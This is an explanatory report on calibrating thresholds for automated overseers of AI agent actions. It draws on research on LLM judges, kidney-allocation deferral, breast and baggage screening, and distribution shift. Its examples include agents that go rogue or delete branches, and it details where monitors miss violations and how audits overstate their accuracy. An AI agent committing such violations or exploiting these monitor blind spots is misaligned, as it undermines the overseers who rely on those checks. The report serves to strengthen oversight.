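People also disagreed more about the pairs that got no verdict. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the rest, so sending such a pair to one person would not settle it reliably.

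A guarantee of overall agreement is also too weak for an overseer of rare violations. In the running case, the overseer could meet a 99% target by accepting everything. The developer should certify the accepted and rejected items separately. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the MAPIE software library, does this by testing pairs of thresholds against a minimum precision for each label and a maximum share of referrals. It then picks the certified pair that refers the fewest items. On simulated scores, it chose thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50 and referred 8% of the test items.

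### Learning a better confidence score

The cascade settles few cases if a judge's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (ICML 2026), Jin, Tao and colleagues found that higher confidence did not always go with more human agreement. They therefore trained a small neural network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences.

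Training compares pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't. The network incurs a loss unless its confidence in the first case exceeds its confidence in the second by at least a margin γ. A large margin separates the cases more clearly but may be impossible to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts γ during training.

The table shows results for a cascade of three open models with a target of 85% agreement. Success is the share of 1,000 random splits in which agreement on the test data met the target.

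| Dataset | Success, simulated annotators | Success, learned confidence | Coverage, simulated annotators | Coverage, learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 36.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 47.6% |

Learned confidence did better on every dataset, but on two it still fell well short of the promised 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. That explanation seems incomplete because the guarantee, like that of Learn then Test, doesn't depend on good scores. Poor ranking should reduce coverage rather than cause missed targets. Noise in the test sets could explain some missed targets, but not why the judge's plain token probabilities met the target in none of the 1,000 splits on HH-RLHF. Some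 assumption of the guarantee probably failed there.

The method also requires a lot of data and computation. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. Under Jin and colleagues' definition of the inputs, five annotators with five examples each give 155 sets of examples, and the judge has to run on every set for each new pair.

### Deferral in kidney allocation

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) refer cases for a different reason in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted, often because the search for a recipient takes too long. Coordinators can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this bypasses patients higher on the waiting list.

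The model estimates the probability that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. The penalty is 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and β for needlessly moving one out of sequence. The kidney should stay in sequence when the probability is at least 1/(1 + β), which is 2/3 for the chosen β of 0.5. Two rule-based models each give a 99% confidence interval for the probability, and a model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. The system defers if neither model recommends an action or if their recommendations conflict.

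It made a decision on 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%. A more complex model stood in for a human reviewer on the deferred kidneys and was right on 70% of them, compared with 82% of all kidneys.

The deferred kidneys were not the hardest cases, however. When only one model made a recommendation, the system acted on it, and it was right for only about 58% of those 3,060 kidneys. A narrow interval means the probability is well known, but a probability of 0.6 still leaves a large chance of error. Pollack and colleagues' rule refers cases because the models had too little data, so its range would shrink as data accumulated. The range derived from C_R would remain even if every probability were exact, because it reflects what a reviewer could find out about the particular case. An overseer of AI actions could reasonably use both ranges.

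### When no reviewer is available

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, and a reviewer may not answer in time, so the software needs a default action. The best default is to return to the single threshold of 0.048, which gives a loss of 1,197 in the running case. Applying "when in doubt, reject" to the whole review range gives a loss of 1,888, and accepting the whole range gives about 1,954. Both are close to the 2,000 lost with no overseer.

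Sometimes a third action is better than accepting or rejecting. Suppose the software can back up the branches before it deletes them, which adds a loss of 0.05 but reduces the loss from a wrongful deletion from 20 to 2. Backing up and proceeding then has a lower expected loss than accepting if p is above about 0.003, and a lower expected loss than rejecting if p is below about 0.32. For the branch deletion, backing up and proceeding has an expected loss of 0.29, compared with 0.88 for rejecting. Holding an action until morning works the same way if the delay does little harm.

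### Whether review only moves the problem

A review range partly moves the threshold problem to the reviewer, who still has to turn doubtful evidence into a label. The reviewer's threshold should use the same error weights as the overseer's, but reflect the mix of cases in the queue. In the running case, about 5% of the referred actions are violations, compared with 1% of the stream. A reviewer who has independent evidence but doesn't see the overseer's scores should reject at a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, while the same reviewer judging the whole stream would need 4.95. A reviewer who applies the whole-stream threshold to the queue will require far too much evidence and let violations through.

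Sending a case to a reviewer is still worthwhile if the reviewer can learn something the overseer couldn't. A person can ask the user which branches they meant, and a stronger model can read the files. If the reviewer sees only the same text and judges it no better, the review takes extra work and adds little. Human reviewers also tend to miss rare violations, and even in this queue 19 of every 20 actions are acceptable.

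## Learn from breast screening and baggage screening

Radiologists who read screening mammograms make the same kind of decision as an overseer. They review many cases, nearly all of them harmless, and either recall a woman for further tests or send her home until the next round. Officers who screen baggage X-rays do much the same. Health services set the threshold for breast screening as policy, but in baggage screening and laboratory versions of it, the threshold moves without anyone deciding to move it.

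### Recall rates as policy

The recall rate, the share of screened women whom a programme calls back, differs widely between countries. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of European programmes from 2013 to 2017, in which rates ranged from 2.9% to 19.8% for first screens and from 1.4% to 9.6% for later ones. Differences in age, screening interval and the mix of first and later screens explained only part of the spread. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) cites an older comparison, in which first-screen rates were 1.4% in the Netherlands and 15% in the United States.

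Many breast screening programmes set a target for the recall rate. Australia suggests 10% for first screens and 5% for later ones, the United Kingdom aims for less than 7% and less than 3%, and the Netherlands wants less than 2.5% overall. A recall target is a budget for rejections, and any such budget implies a cost ratio, which programmes usually leave unstated.

This may be one reason studies of the "optimal" recall rate disagree so much. One American study put it at 12% to 14% and another at 7% to 9%. A reply to the second study argued for 3% to 4% at one centre. The programmes studied screen different women at different intervals, so they needn't share an optimum. But even two otherwise identical programmes would have different optimal rates if one considered a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless recall and the other 50 times.

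### The Dutch recall curve

Dutch radiologists used to recall only about 1% of women. A simulation published in 2005 suggested that they would find considerably more cancers if they recalled more women, though the gain would level off at higher rates. The screening programme advised them to recall about 2%. The ROCS study (Recall and detection Of breast Cancer in Screening) by van der Waal and colleagues tested that advice in ordinary practice.

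From March to June 2019, 21 radiologists read mammograms as usual and also rated each one on a tablet by swiping on a continuous scale from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion). They had to give a score above 0 to any woman they wanted to recall. The tablet photographed the case number on the reading screen so that the researchers could match scores to outcomes. The scores ranked the cases but were not probabilities. In June 2024 the screening organisation supplied the outcomes, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

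The final data contained 40,829 readings of 32,980 women's mammograms, and 315 of the readings were of women with cancer. Individual radiologists wanted to recall 2.26% of cases. The programme recalled 2.33% of the women after a second radiologist read each mammogram and the two settled any disagreement. The AUROC was 0.91, close to the overseer's 0.92 in the running case.

Because the scores were continuous, van der Waal and colleagues could move the cut-off after the fact and count how many cancers each recall rate would have found. The number found rises steeply up to a recall rate of about 2% and levels off between 2% and 3%. The table gives their predictions for changing the current rate. The last column, calculated from those predictions, shows how many needless recalls the programme would add for each extra cancer found, or avoid for each extra cancer missed.

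| Change in recall rate | Change in cancers found per 1,000 screens | Needless recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | 14 |
| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | 18 |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | 35 |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | 33 |

The last two figures should rise with the recall rate, so the small drop from 35 to 33 is probably rounding or noise. The figures imply that the current recall rate is the best of the five if missing a cancer is about 18 to 33 times as bad as a needless recall. The running case's ratio of 20 falls within that range.

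Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists work at a point that seems to optimise the trade-off, because the curve bends there. That isn't quite enough evidence. The bend shows where extra recalls start to yield fewer cancers, but whether those cancers are still worth finding depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall. The paper's closing remark that the range is a matter of policy seems the better reading.

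As in the running case, the average rejection is a poor guide to the cases right at the threshold. About 26% of the cases that individual radiologists wanted to recall were cancers, but if they recalled five more women per 1,000, only about 3% of those additional women would have cancer. The 26% figure therefore doesn't show that radiologists could recall many more women without wasting much effort.

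The curve may be so flat above the current rate because some of the missed cancers looked normal to the radiologists. A single radiologist caught 75% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 1.7% of the other women, which gives a d′ of 2.8 by the usual formula, while the AUROC implies only 1.9. The two figures can differ when the evidence varies more among cancers than among healthy women, and the scores for cancers did span the whole scale. Lowering the threshold catches borderline cases first, and the threshold has to fall very far to catch a cancer that a radiologist scored at −90.

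### Making radiologists recall fewer women

The ROCS predictions assume that radiologists told to recall fewer women would drop the least suspicious ones. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues tested a similar restriction in a laboratory. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of which were cancers, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall as many cases as they liked in the first session, at most 30 (15%) in the second, and at most 20 (10%) in the third. Software kept a running count, and the radiologists could change earlier decisions.

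The table gives the results for the median radiologist. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| | Free recall | At most 15% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, out of 20 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 180 | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Reported AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude that the caps significantly reduced the radiologists' performance, partly because the AUROC fell. But d′ hardly changed, and the fall in AUROC is probably an artefact of how the study collected ratings. The radiologists rated their confidence only for cases they recalled, so all the other cases were tied. With so many ties, the AUROC comes close to the average of the hit rate and the correct-accept rate, which is 0.75 for the 10% cap and 0.785 for the 15% cap. The caps apparently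 made the radiologists stricter but no worse at telling the cases apart.

Both caps still did more harm than good on this set of cases, under any plausible weighting of a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall. Under the first cap, readers missed three more cancers and recalled 20 fewer healthy women. Under the second, they missed another two cancers and recalled only about five fewer healthy women than under the first. A perfect reader limited to 20 recalls could have found all 20 cancers, but these readers used nine of the 20 on healthy women.

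Only five radiologists took part, and they all went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected the later sessions. They also had no earlier images for comparison and knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, which may be why they recalled a quarter of the cases when free to choose.

### Misses when targets are rare

An airport screener clears or rejects each tray from its image, often in about six seconds, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A rejection usually leads to a search by hand. Screeners also reject trays that are too cluttered to judge, so a rejection is closer to a referral than to a final label.

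In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage images for tools. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

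Part of the rise in misses is optimal under signal detection theory. For an observer who has a d′ of 3 and treats both errors as equally bad, the best criterion misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and 51% when only 1% do. By that standard, people who miss 30% at the lower prevalence still report targets too readily. Missing 30% would be right for this observer if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the best criterion would miss 17%. Whether the low-prevalence effect is a fault therefore depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and a missed weapon is surely more than five times as bad as an unnecessary bag search.

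*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials had a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. The rarer targets made people stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. These standard deviations measure how much the criterion varies between people, so 1.80 is not the change in c itself. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero.

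The shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in how common targets were. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers didn't shift reliably less than novices, so training doesn't seem to protect against the shift.

Telling people after every trial whether they had been right enlarged the shift by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one. Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, though all six estimates of their effect came from one publication.

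Without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction. When sorting items into a vaguely defined category, they may widen it as clear examples become rare. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. Caruso and colleagues describe it as weak or absent in visual search, but "harmful" is a vaguely defined category, so the effect could matter for people who review an AI system's answers. As the system improves, a reviewer could begin to reject answers that would have passed a year earlier.

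The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts. This may be because studies with weak results went unpublished, but real differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked the data they needed. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets on 2% to 5% of trials, and very few had them on less than 1%.

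Some experiments find that people don't miss more targets when targets are rare. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, saw no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond faster when targets are rare and can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. Later experiments found that this chance helps much less when the search is difficult.

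### Comparing the remedies

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove it, and neither did showing half of the display at a time or telling people which parts they hadn't looked at. Wolfe's group tried seven changes in one set of experiments, and only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

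One method is to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback into a long series with rare targets and no feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a series of 1,000 trials with targets on 2% of them, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 trials with targets on half. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made them more willing to report a target. Two later studies, one of laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners, found both this shift and a higher d′. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

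False feedback also works by moving the criterion. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms, and d′ didn't change significantly. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. In a second experiment, participants read invented figures for both misses and false alarms. Misses didn't fall, but false alarms still rose. The method therefore looks unreliable, and it's also objectionable because it means lying to reviewers.

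Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for any of three targets, some rarer than others. Awarding more points for the rarer ones led to faster responses and fewer misses than awarding the same for all, but the effect of rarity remained. Among earlier experiments with a single target, one found that rewards restored detection of rare targets, but two contradicted it. In another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, emphasising the medical importance of the search, which costs nothing, reduced misses. Having people sign a pledge to do their best helped them find letters but not cancers.

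The evidence for inserted test cases is stronger. Many countries require an airport screening system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. It is used mainly to train screeners and check their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases also improve detection of real targets. They scattered 50 test trials, each with a target and feedback, among the ordinary trials of a letter search. In all four experiments, people found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

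Test trials mainly helped people find targets that resembled the ones in the tests. When people looked for both a T and an O but every test trial contained a T, they got no better at finding the O. In another experiment, 80% of the test trials contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the first letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the second rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter that appeared most often in the tests, which may explain the difference. Test trials without feedback still helped people find the frequent letter, so the benefit seems to come mainly from making targets appear more common.

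Becker and colleagues suspect that their test trials improved discrimination and didn't merely make people more lenient, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. Chen and Howe, whose task produced more false alarms, compared two protocols with the same workload. In one, two observers read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one observer read each image, and the time saved went to test images that raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The test images made observers more lenient, but neither of the two experiments found convincing evidence of a higher d′. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the idea to a clinical trial, but after these results they advised against one.

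Evidence on double reading is mixed. One laboratory study found that it reduces the low-prevalence effect, while another found that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. The Dutch data suggest that it helps in practice. Individual radiologists caught 75% of the cancers and would have recalled 2.26% of cases, while the two-reader procedure caught 82% and recalled 2.33%. Finding more cancers with almost no extra recalls is a gain in discrimination, which changing the threshold could not provide. If the two readers' misses had been independent, though, at least one of them would have noticed about 94% of the cancers, and some cancers were probably invisible to everyone.

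### When people set the threshold themselves

The radiologists and screeners above did the detecting themselves. A developer who adjusts an overseer instead chooses a threshold for a machine, and people are poor at that too. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students run a simulated factory. A warning system marked each product as faulty or intact, and the students could reset its threshold after every ten products. They always knew what share of products was faulty (15% or 85%) and the penalty for each error. In some batches they lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed.

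One third of the students saw nothing more, and they lost an average of 11.75 points per product. Another third saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate that each threshold would produce, and they lost 9.87. The last third saw predictive values, which are the shares of warnings and of "intact" verdicts that would be correct, and they lost 8.67. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable. The groups finished in the same order in a second experiment with 57 students.

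Students who saw predictive values adjusted their thresholds well to the share of faulty products but almost ignored the costs of errors. With 15% of products faulty, the best threshold was a likelihood ratio of 2.4 when misses were costlier and 13.6 when false alarms were. These students chose 5.6 and 6.8 on average, so their threshold rose by a factor of 1.2 when it should have risen by a factor of nearly six.

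When Botzer and colleagues asked the students how they had decided, many said they had looked for a threshold at which one of the two displayed values was about 95% and the other about 85%. The 95% may come from their statistics courses, where it is the usual confidence level. This approach gave nearly the right threshold as long as the costs mattered less than the share of faults.

In the running case, that habit would let through all or nearly all of the 100 violations. If the overseer accepts everything, 99% of its accept labels are correct, so someone content with 95% would conclude that no overseer is needed. Someone who wants 95% of rejections to be correct would catch fewer than one violation. A display for setting an overseer's threshold should therefore also show the expected loss at the chosen cost ratio, or at least the number of violations accepted and acceptable actions rejected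 in a typical day. Botzer and colleagues didn't test such a display, but it would spare people the step that their participants got wrong.

### Which findings apply to an overseer

A fixed threshold in software doesn't get stricter after a thousand harmless actions. If the overseer scores each action in a separate call, it also can't learn from earlier actions that violations are rare, so the low-prevalence effect shouldn't arise in its human form. A prompted model's criterion can still shift for other reasons, such as a stated base rate or a different order of answer options. Something like the human effect could also appear if one conversation covers many actions, or if the developer keeps retraining the overseer on its own confirmed verdicts, nearly all of which are "acceptable". Developers can easily test the first possibility by scoring the same labelled actions alone and then after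 50 harmless ones.

Findings about screeners giving up too early mostly depend on human attention and haste. An overseer that receives the whole action in one pass can't stop looking halfway, although one that chooses which files to open might. Pledges and false performance figures are meant to motivate people, and there is little reason to expect them to improve a classifier. Test cases inserted into an overseer's stream can be used to measure its miss rate, but they won't improve its next judgment if each call is separate.

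The recall curve carries over to automated overseers almost unchanged because it needs only scores and outcomes. The software can store every score, so a developer doesn't need a tablet and a camera. Outcomes are harder to collect. Most cancers that a radiologist misses eventually cause symptoms, and the Dutch researchers could collect those diagnoses five years later. If an overseer accepts an AI agent's violation, it may never come to light unless somebody checks the accepted actions.

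People have to do much of that looking, and the low-prevalence effect applies to them in full. Its severity depends on which actions they see. At the best single threshold in the running case, 14% of rejected actions are violations, so a reviewer who checks those sees violations fairly often. Among accepted actions, only about one in 230 is a violation, which is rarer than in nearly all the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected. *Cognitive Science*, from the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that a human auditor might see a stream that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to sustain attention. It lists remedies as a subject still to explore.

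Violations missed in such an audit also make the overseer look better than it is. If auditors miss 30% of the violations in a sample of accepted actions, a true false omission rate of 0.7% will appear as 0.49% and fall within a budget of 0.5%. Rechecking everything the auditors flag would remove their false alarms but wouldn't recover the violations they missed.

Mixing known violations into the audit would make violations less rare for the auditor and show what share of them the auditor misses, so the developer can correct the estimate. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the inserted cases should cover every kind of violation that matters, since auditors may otherwise get better at finding deleted branches but not leaked passwords. The developer has to exclude the inserted cases when calculating the false omission rate.

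Auditors could also give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, as the Dutch radiologists did. The developer could then send everything that scores above a low cut-off for a second look, and change the cut-off without repeating the audit. When violations are rare, people may give lower scores as well as fewer yes verdicts, so the developer would still need the inserted cases to check where the cut-off belongs.

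## Keep the threshold valid when the cases or the overseer change

A correctly set threshold can become wrong if violations become rarer or more common, the agent takes on new kinds of work, or the developer replaces the model behind the overseer. A change in the base rate of violations is the easiest of these to handle, because a single formula corrects for it.

### When only the base rate changes

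Suppose a developer calibrates the running case's overseer on a test set in which half the items are violations, then deploys it where 1% of actions are violations. The software rejects everything that scores 0.048 or more. On the test set, that score corresponded to evidence half a standard deviation below the average for acceptable actions, so the software rejects 69% of acceptable actions, or about 6,840. It misses less than one violation on average, but the loss is about 6,850, compared with 2,000 for accepting everything.

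Bayes' rule supplies the correction. A new base rate changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so if the base rate moves from π₀ to π₁, the log-odds of every score move by the same amount:

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

Going from 50% to 1% means subtracting about 4.6 from the log-odds. If the overseer gives the branch deletion a score of 0.93, the correction lowers its log-odds from 2.6 to −2.0, which is a probability of 0.12. With corrected scores, the threshold of 0.048 is right again and the loss is 1,197.

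Smaller changes matter too. The table shows the loss in the running case if the base rate moves away from 1% after the developer sets the threshold.

| New base rate | Accept everything | Old threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 443 | 182 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,197 | 1,197 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 4,548 | 3,092 |

If violations become ten times rarer, the old threshold does more harm than having no overseer, and even the corrected one barely helps.

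The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that violations and acceptable items each look the way they did before. Flores and colleagues call this label shift. The assumption is plausible if the same users are making more of the same mistakes. It is much less plausible if violations have increased because somebody found a new way to attack the agent, since the new violations may produce quite different evidence. The correction also requires scores that were calibrated at the old base rate.

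The developer still has to find out the new base rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical triage, uses a small labelled pilot for this. It adds one constant to the log-odds of every score, chosen so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in the pilot. It then chooses thresholds on a second labelled set and measures the results on a third. In the running case, the 2,000 random labels that were enough for Platt scaling would also be enough for this pilot.

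An older method by Saerens and colleagues needs no new labels. It corrects the scores using a guess at the new base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that the method assumes calibrated scores, which modern neural networks often don't produce. The paper found that the method performed very well once the scores were suitably calibrated.

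A typed decision model has no known starting base rate because it was never trained on the task. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) used the model's average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. After simulated changes in class frequencies, this method lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. It had no reliable effect on the other three datasets, and recalibration with labels did far better. The label-free method seems worth using as a stopgap while labels are being collected.

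### Precision when violations are rare

A change in the base rate also changes the share of rejected cases that are actually bad. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on sessions of coding agents. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4% of the 108 sessions in which the agent went rogue and 5.6% of the 108 matched clean sessions. The table applies those two rates to other base rates. Its last column gives the cost ratio above which rejecting the flagged sessions has a lower loss than accepting every session.

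| Base rate | Precision | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set) | 94% | 0.06 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 |

Felicia and colleagues report the 60% figure and call 8.1% a realistic base rate. But 8.1% is the share of rogue sessions in their larger test set, which they chose, and an agent in ordinary use may well go rogue far less often. The 5.6% is also based on only six sessions out of 108. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 2.6% to 11.6%, which gives a precision of about 42% to 76% at a base rate of 8.1%.

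People carry precision over from one stream to another as if it were a fixed property of the detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example in which a detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools where at least 82% of the items were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, with the hit rate for that pool and the detector's false-alarm rate, predicted 17.7%.

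The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of acceptable items the overseer sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. All three detectors it compared on this point flagged deliberately difficult harmless sessions more often than ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate can therefore change even when the base rate doesn't, and the log-odds correction can't correct for that.

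### When the cases themselves change

Ordinary traffic differs from place to place. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that thresholds set to flag 1% of one pool of ordinary requests flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a larger jump after setting thresholds for a text-similarity guardrail on two models' replies. The thresholds flagged none of the 192 acceptable replies used to set them, for either model. On replies to new request templates, with source material in new formats, they flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Zero flags in 192 replies would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.6%, so chance in the first sample can't explain the difference.

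Brom's audit tested how well a threshold chosen in one language works in others. The MASSIVE collection contains the same requests in 52 locales (combinations of language and region), so the topics and answer options stayed fixed. He chose a threshold for Jev on 1,000 English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy among the answers accepted without review, and applied it to the other 51 locales. Thresholds chosen this way reliably met the target in 8 of them. In the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds missed it, depending on the locale. Learn then Test did no better than picking the threshold by its observed accuracy, because the method's guarantee covers only cases from the same stream as those used to choose the threshold.

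Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so it didn't reveal which locales would miss the 95% target. The result depended on the margin above the target. In English, Jev's accepted answers were right 96.2% of the time, so they could lose 1.2 points before missing 95%. Every locale met the target if accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and missed it if accuracy fell by 1.2 or more. Ordinary typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but thresholds set on clean text also failed in 9 of 12 noisy conditions.

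A deliberately stricter threshold can leave room for the base rate to rise. In the running case, a score threshold of 0.065 only just meets a false-omission budget of 0.5%, so any rise in the base rate would push the false-omission rate over it. The threshold of 0.01 that Learn then Test certified would stay within the budget until the base rate reached about 2.6%. However, it adds many false rejects and protects only against a change in the base rate.

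The usual remedy is to collect labels from the new stream, but this isn't always enough when the overseer is weak. When Brom used Learn then Test to reset the released Laya model's threshold separately in each of 51 locales, the guarantee held in 35. But in the median locale, the software then settled only 45 of every 1,000 requests by itself.

### When the overseer changes

Developers often retrain or replace an overseer and keep its old threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this. The model in the study read a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past a fragile object, and gave a probability for each of 12 outcomes. The software rejected the push if the probabilities of the hazardous outcomes added up to more than 0.23, a threshold chosen for the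 original, accurate model.

They then trained the model further on comparisons in which a truthful judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. With the old threshold, false rejects rose from 1.7% of situations to about 13%, and false accepts fell from 3.7% to none. This training can reward an outcome that never happens, because the outcome only has to be closer to what happened than the alternative is. About 40 percentage points of the model's probability moved to outcomes that never occurred in the situation described, many of them hazards.

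Resetting the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss, so the model still ranked the situations well enough. But choosing the new threshold required the true outcomes, and developers use comparisons when true outcomes are hard to get. The size of the effect depends on the setup. When Shi and colleagues excluded physically impossible outcomes, some of which had gained probability, the average loss became too small to establish. Another result may be more relevant to ordinary retraining. They trained a copy of the model on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, which contained no new information, and false rejects still rose to 5.9%.

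Changing a model's prompt can make a threshold as unreliable as retraining the model can. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised the rate to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold for the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Rewording the prompt in formal language had little effect.

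The easiest safeguard is to keep a frozen set of labelled items and rescore it with each new version of the judge before deployment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends this after comparing old and new judges on the same material and finding that newer ones weren't consistently harsher or more lenient. If the new scores are all higher or lower but in the same order, recalibration is enough. If the order has changed, no single curve can restore the old scores, and the developer has to rescore anything they want to compare with the new judge. If the new scores no longer distinguish the items, the developer shouldn't use the new judge.

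Scoring the frozen set regularly also helps to separate a change in the overseer from a change in the agent, since the items never change. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem using two changes to a judge that a developer might not notice: a smaller model with the same prompt, and the same model with a harsher prompt. A frozen set can't reveal new behavior by the agent, so the developer needs fresh labels to detect it.

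### Label accepted items as well as rejected ones

Checking only rejected items produces what medical researchers call verification bias. It is easy to do, because somebody has often looked at those items already. In the running case, the software rejects about 414 actions, 58 of which are violations. A developer who labels all 414 learns the exact precision but nothing about the 42 violations among the accepted actions. If the developer treats the labeled actions as representative, they will conclude that 14% of all actions are violations and that the overseer caught every one.

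The bias also pushes the threshold toward accepting more. Every mistake the developer can see is a false reject, and the obvious way to reduce false rejects is to reject less. After a few rounds of adjustment, the software may accept nearly everything while its record keeps looking better.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that, for search systems, labels on the items a system includes can't certify anything about the items it left out. Labelling a few accepted items isn't enough if the developer averages all the labels together. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each outcome equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. If people check every item above 0.5 and almost none below, the average of the checked items is close to 0.75.

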